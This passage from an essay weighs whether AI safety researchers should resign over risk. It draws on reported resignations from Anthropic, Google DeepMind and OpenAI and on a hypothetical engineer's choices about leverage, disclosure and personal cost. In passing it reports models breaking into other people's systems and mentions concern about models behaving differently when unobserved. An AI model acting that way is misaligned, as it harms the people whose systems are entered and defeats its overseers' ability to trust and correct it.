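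Coxon left the industry, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports, and gave interviews. He also asked other researchers to reconsider their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He closed by asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

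Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explained his own resignation on LinkedIn the following Monday. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that the understanding of how to make AI systems' goals match people's is "extremely rudimentary". In the post, he also asked the companies to coordinate and end their "manic race".

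David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he blamed his departure on a culture of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

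According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson asked companies to use more of the safety expertise that other fields already have, and to develop the science needed to make models behave well when unobserved before building much more capable ones. He had considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But his team had little time for anything except the next launch, and he decided that the companies needed outside pressure, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention and said that the decision to speak was his own.

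These seven people don't represent everyone who leaves, because reporters write about the resignations that come with a warning. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity* lists several more such resignations from OpenAI alone. Someone who left over the same worry but said nothing would not appear in any of these accounts.

Their testimony is also strong on different points. Robinson saw how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, so his claim that launches were too rushed for proper care deserves considerable weight. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that it would do so under pressure, but outsiders can judge that forecast almost as well as he can.

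### What Coxon's resignation changed

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had equity in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to help its share price because he criticised both companies. Giving up money is good evidence that someone believes what he says, but no evidence that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken causes.

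Few resignations have had as large an audience as his. The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios counted 115 million views, which can include several by the same person.

Coxon's message was not new. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why it spread when earlier warnings had not. It probably spread partly because people still at Anthropic backed him, which made it hard to dismiss him as one alarmed young man who had been there for four months. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees were the most concerned.

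Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed parts of the proposal, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, endorsed its direction. These responses were not solely due to Coxon, because the push to slow down had begun before the resignation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown two days earlier, as RMF24 reports. More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter on pacing, and both companies had already paused some of their work after their models broke into other people's systems.

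Amodei might have published the same essay that week without Coxon. The attention to the resignation may have led him to publish it sooner or his rivals to answer faster, and such a prominent resignation presumably affected what executives felt they had to say. Its effect on what they do is much harder to find. A company document that changed a training plan and cited the resignation as a reason would be stronger evidence of influence, but none has become public.

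R should expect far less attention than Coxon, who spoke about human extinction when rogue AI agents were widely in the news. R wants six more months of safeguards on one product.

### Leaving the project to the less worried

Many people in AI object that when worried staff resign, the project continues with people who worry less. The Next Web makes a similar point about whole companies.

OpenAI's experience in 2024 supports the objection. The company dissolved its superalignment team after the team's leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures that August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Any influence the remaining safety staff gained from the first resignations was not enough to keep many of them.

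People who defend leaving reply that departures can strengthen those who stay. Managers who have just lost one expert will find it harder to lose another, and they now know that employees may really leave. In Hirschman's theory, that threat is what makes voice effective. Hubinger and Marks spoke up the day after Coxon resigned and kept their jobs, at least at first. Their example also weakens one reason for resigning, which is to be able to speak bluntly. They did so while Anthropic employed them, though Hinton had felt unable to at Google.

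An invented example shows what must be true for the reply to work. Suppose 40 of the 200 people on R's product are worried, and half of those would sign a demand for delay. Their 20 signatures would be just enough to persuade the managers. Now ten of the worried people leave, and only one of their ten successors is worried. That leaves 31 worried people. If half of them sign, the demand gets only 15 or 16 signatures and fails. It succeeds only if the departures raise the proportion of worried people willing to sign to about two thirds. That could happen after a dramatic resignation, but the people who leave were probably among the most likely to sign.

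Managers feel the loss of an expert most in the first weeks, before they have found a successor, while the change in who works there takes longer. R cares about a launch three months away, so the short-term gain in leverage may matter more to R than to somebody who hopes to shape the company over ten years.

The objection is also weaker for capability researchers. Leike, Sharma, Chughtai and Robinson did safety work, so their departures may have left fewer people looking for danger, while Coxon's left one fewer person making models more capable. R's case is closer to Coxon's, except that the company would also lose R's knowledge of how the method fails. R can reduce that loss by writing the failures down for the safety group before leaving.

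### Whether leavers must explain themselves

R owes the managers an explanation, because giving one is a small burden and they can't learn anything from the resignation without it. R should also give one to their successor, who is about to take on the same moral problem and may not know it exists.

A duty to tell the public is harder to establish. People may leave a job for private reasons, and someone exhausted by months of argument shouldn't have to become a public figure. But if the company has told customers that its most careful engineer built the product, R's silence would mislead them, because they would go on trusting a judgement that R has withdrawn. R should then correct the impression, though two sentences may be enough. R also has a reason to speak if the danger is serious and nobody else who has seen the evidence has described it. That reason is much weaker if a colleague has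 already given regulators the same account.

Those who do speak should separate what they saw from what they fear, as Coxon did with Axios. A vague warning such as Sharma's can frighten people without giving anyone a way to respond. He may have had good reasons for being vague, including duties to former colleagues, but a reader can't tell whether he objected to a particular decision, the whole industry or something more personal.

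People who resign on grounds of conscience should also disclose their financial interests. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about Robinson's resignation, reports that some readers wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for this reason to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That seems reasonable. Large holdings don't necessarily make criticism less believable, since they give the critic a motive to protect the company, but they do affect how much courage the criticism took.

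R's duty of confidentiality continues after the resignation, with the same limits. A new employer has no more right to the method or the test logs than a newspaper has. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July 2026, took a similar position on the three dismissed safety researchers. According to 爱范儿, he thought such researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that it mattered a great deal what kind of information OpenAI was accusing them of mishandling.

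R can still say a lot without breaching confidentiality. Robinson criticised a company's culture, Chughtai the state of alignment research and Coxon a race between companies, and none of them needed to publish a technical secret. R could write, "I resigned because I think the product needs safeguards that the company has decided not to wait for." Outsiders can't check this, but a regulator could ask R what it means. R should also refuse, as Kokotajlo did, to sign anything when leaving that would forbid such a statement.

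### What personal cost excuses

Coxon gave up shares at 27 and said he was leaving the industry. His choice isn't a fair standard for a colleague whose child needs expensive treatment, or whose right to live in the country depends on the job. A researcher on an American H-1B work visa normally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. The visas of a spouse and children usually depend on the same job.

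Hardships like these can excuse a person without making the work right. If a researcher with heavy debts finishes a product that should not launch, she has still contributed to a wrong, but she deserves less blame than someone who could easily have refused.

How far a loss excuses someone depends partly on whether it is a hardship or a missed gain. R would lose $2 million in unvested shares, but R has skills that other employers want and would not become poor. A junior colleague might lose only $50,000 and be unable to pay the rent. The colleague has the better excuse, despite losing less.

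It also matters that R is helping to create the risk. Suppose resigning publicly would have a 20% chance of winning the delay. On the earlier figures, it would then cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points (0.2 × 3 − 0.4). If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, resigning would save two lives in expectation, at a cost to R of $1 million each. Morality doesn't usually require a bystander to pay that much to save a stranger. But a haulier must repair his lorry's brakes even if he has a mortgage to pay, and while R prepares the product for launch, R is more like the haulier than the bystander. R's duty is less clear than the haulier's, because the product is useful and a competent colleague thinks the danger is small.

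Most people have options that require less sacrifice than resigning, and this is the strongest limit on the excuse. The researcher on a visa can still write a memorandum or ask for a transfer. If she fears dismissal, she can report a failed test to a regulator in confidence, or answer truthfully when an evaluator asks about it. Even though her situation excuses her from resigning next week, she still has a duty to tell the safety group what she has seen.

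People can make it easier to refuse or leave later by keeping a year's expenses in savings or quietly looking for another visa sponsor. Someone who has worried about the work for two years and then takes out a large loan against unvested shares is partly responsible for the hardship that leaving would cause. R and a few other well-paid engineers could also set up a fund to cover six months' rent and an immigration lawyer for anyone who leaves over safety. The junior colleague could then afford to resign, which at present only R can.
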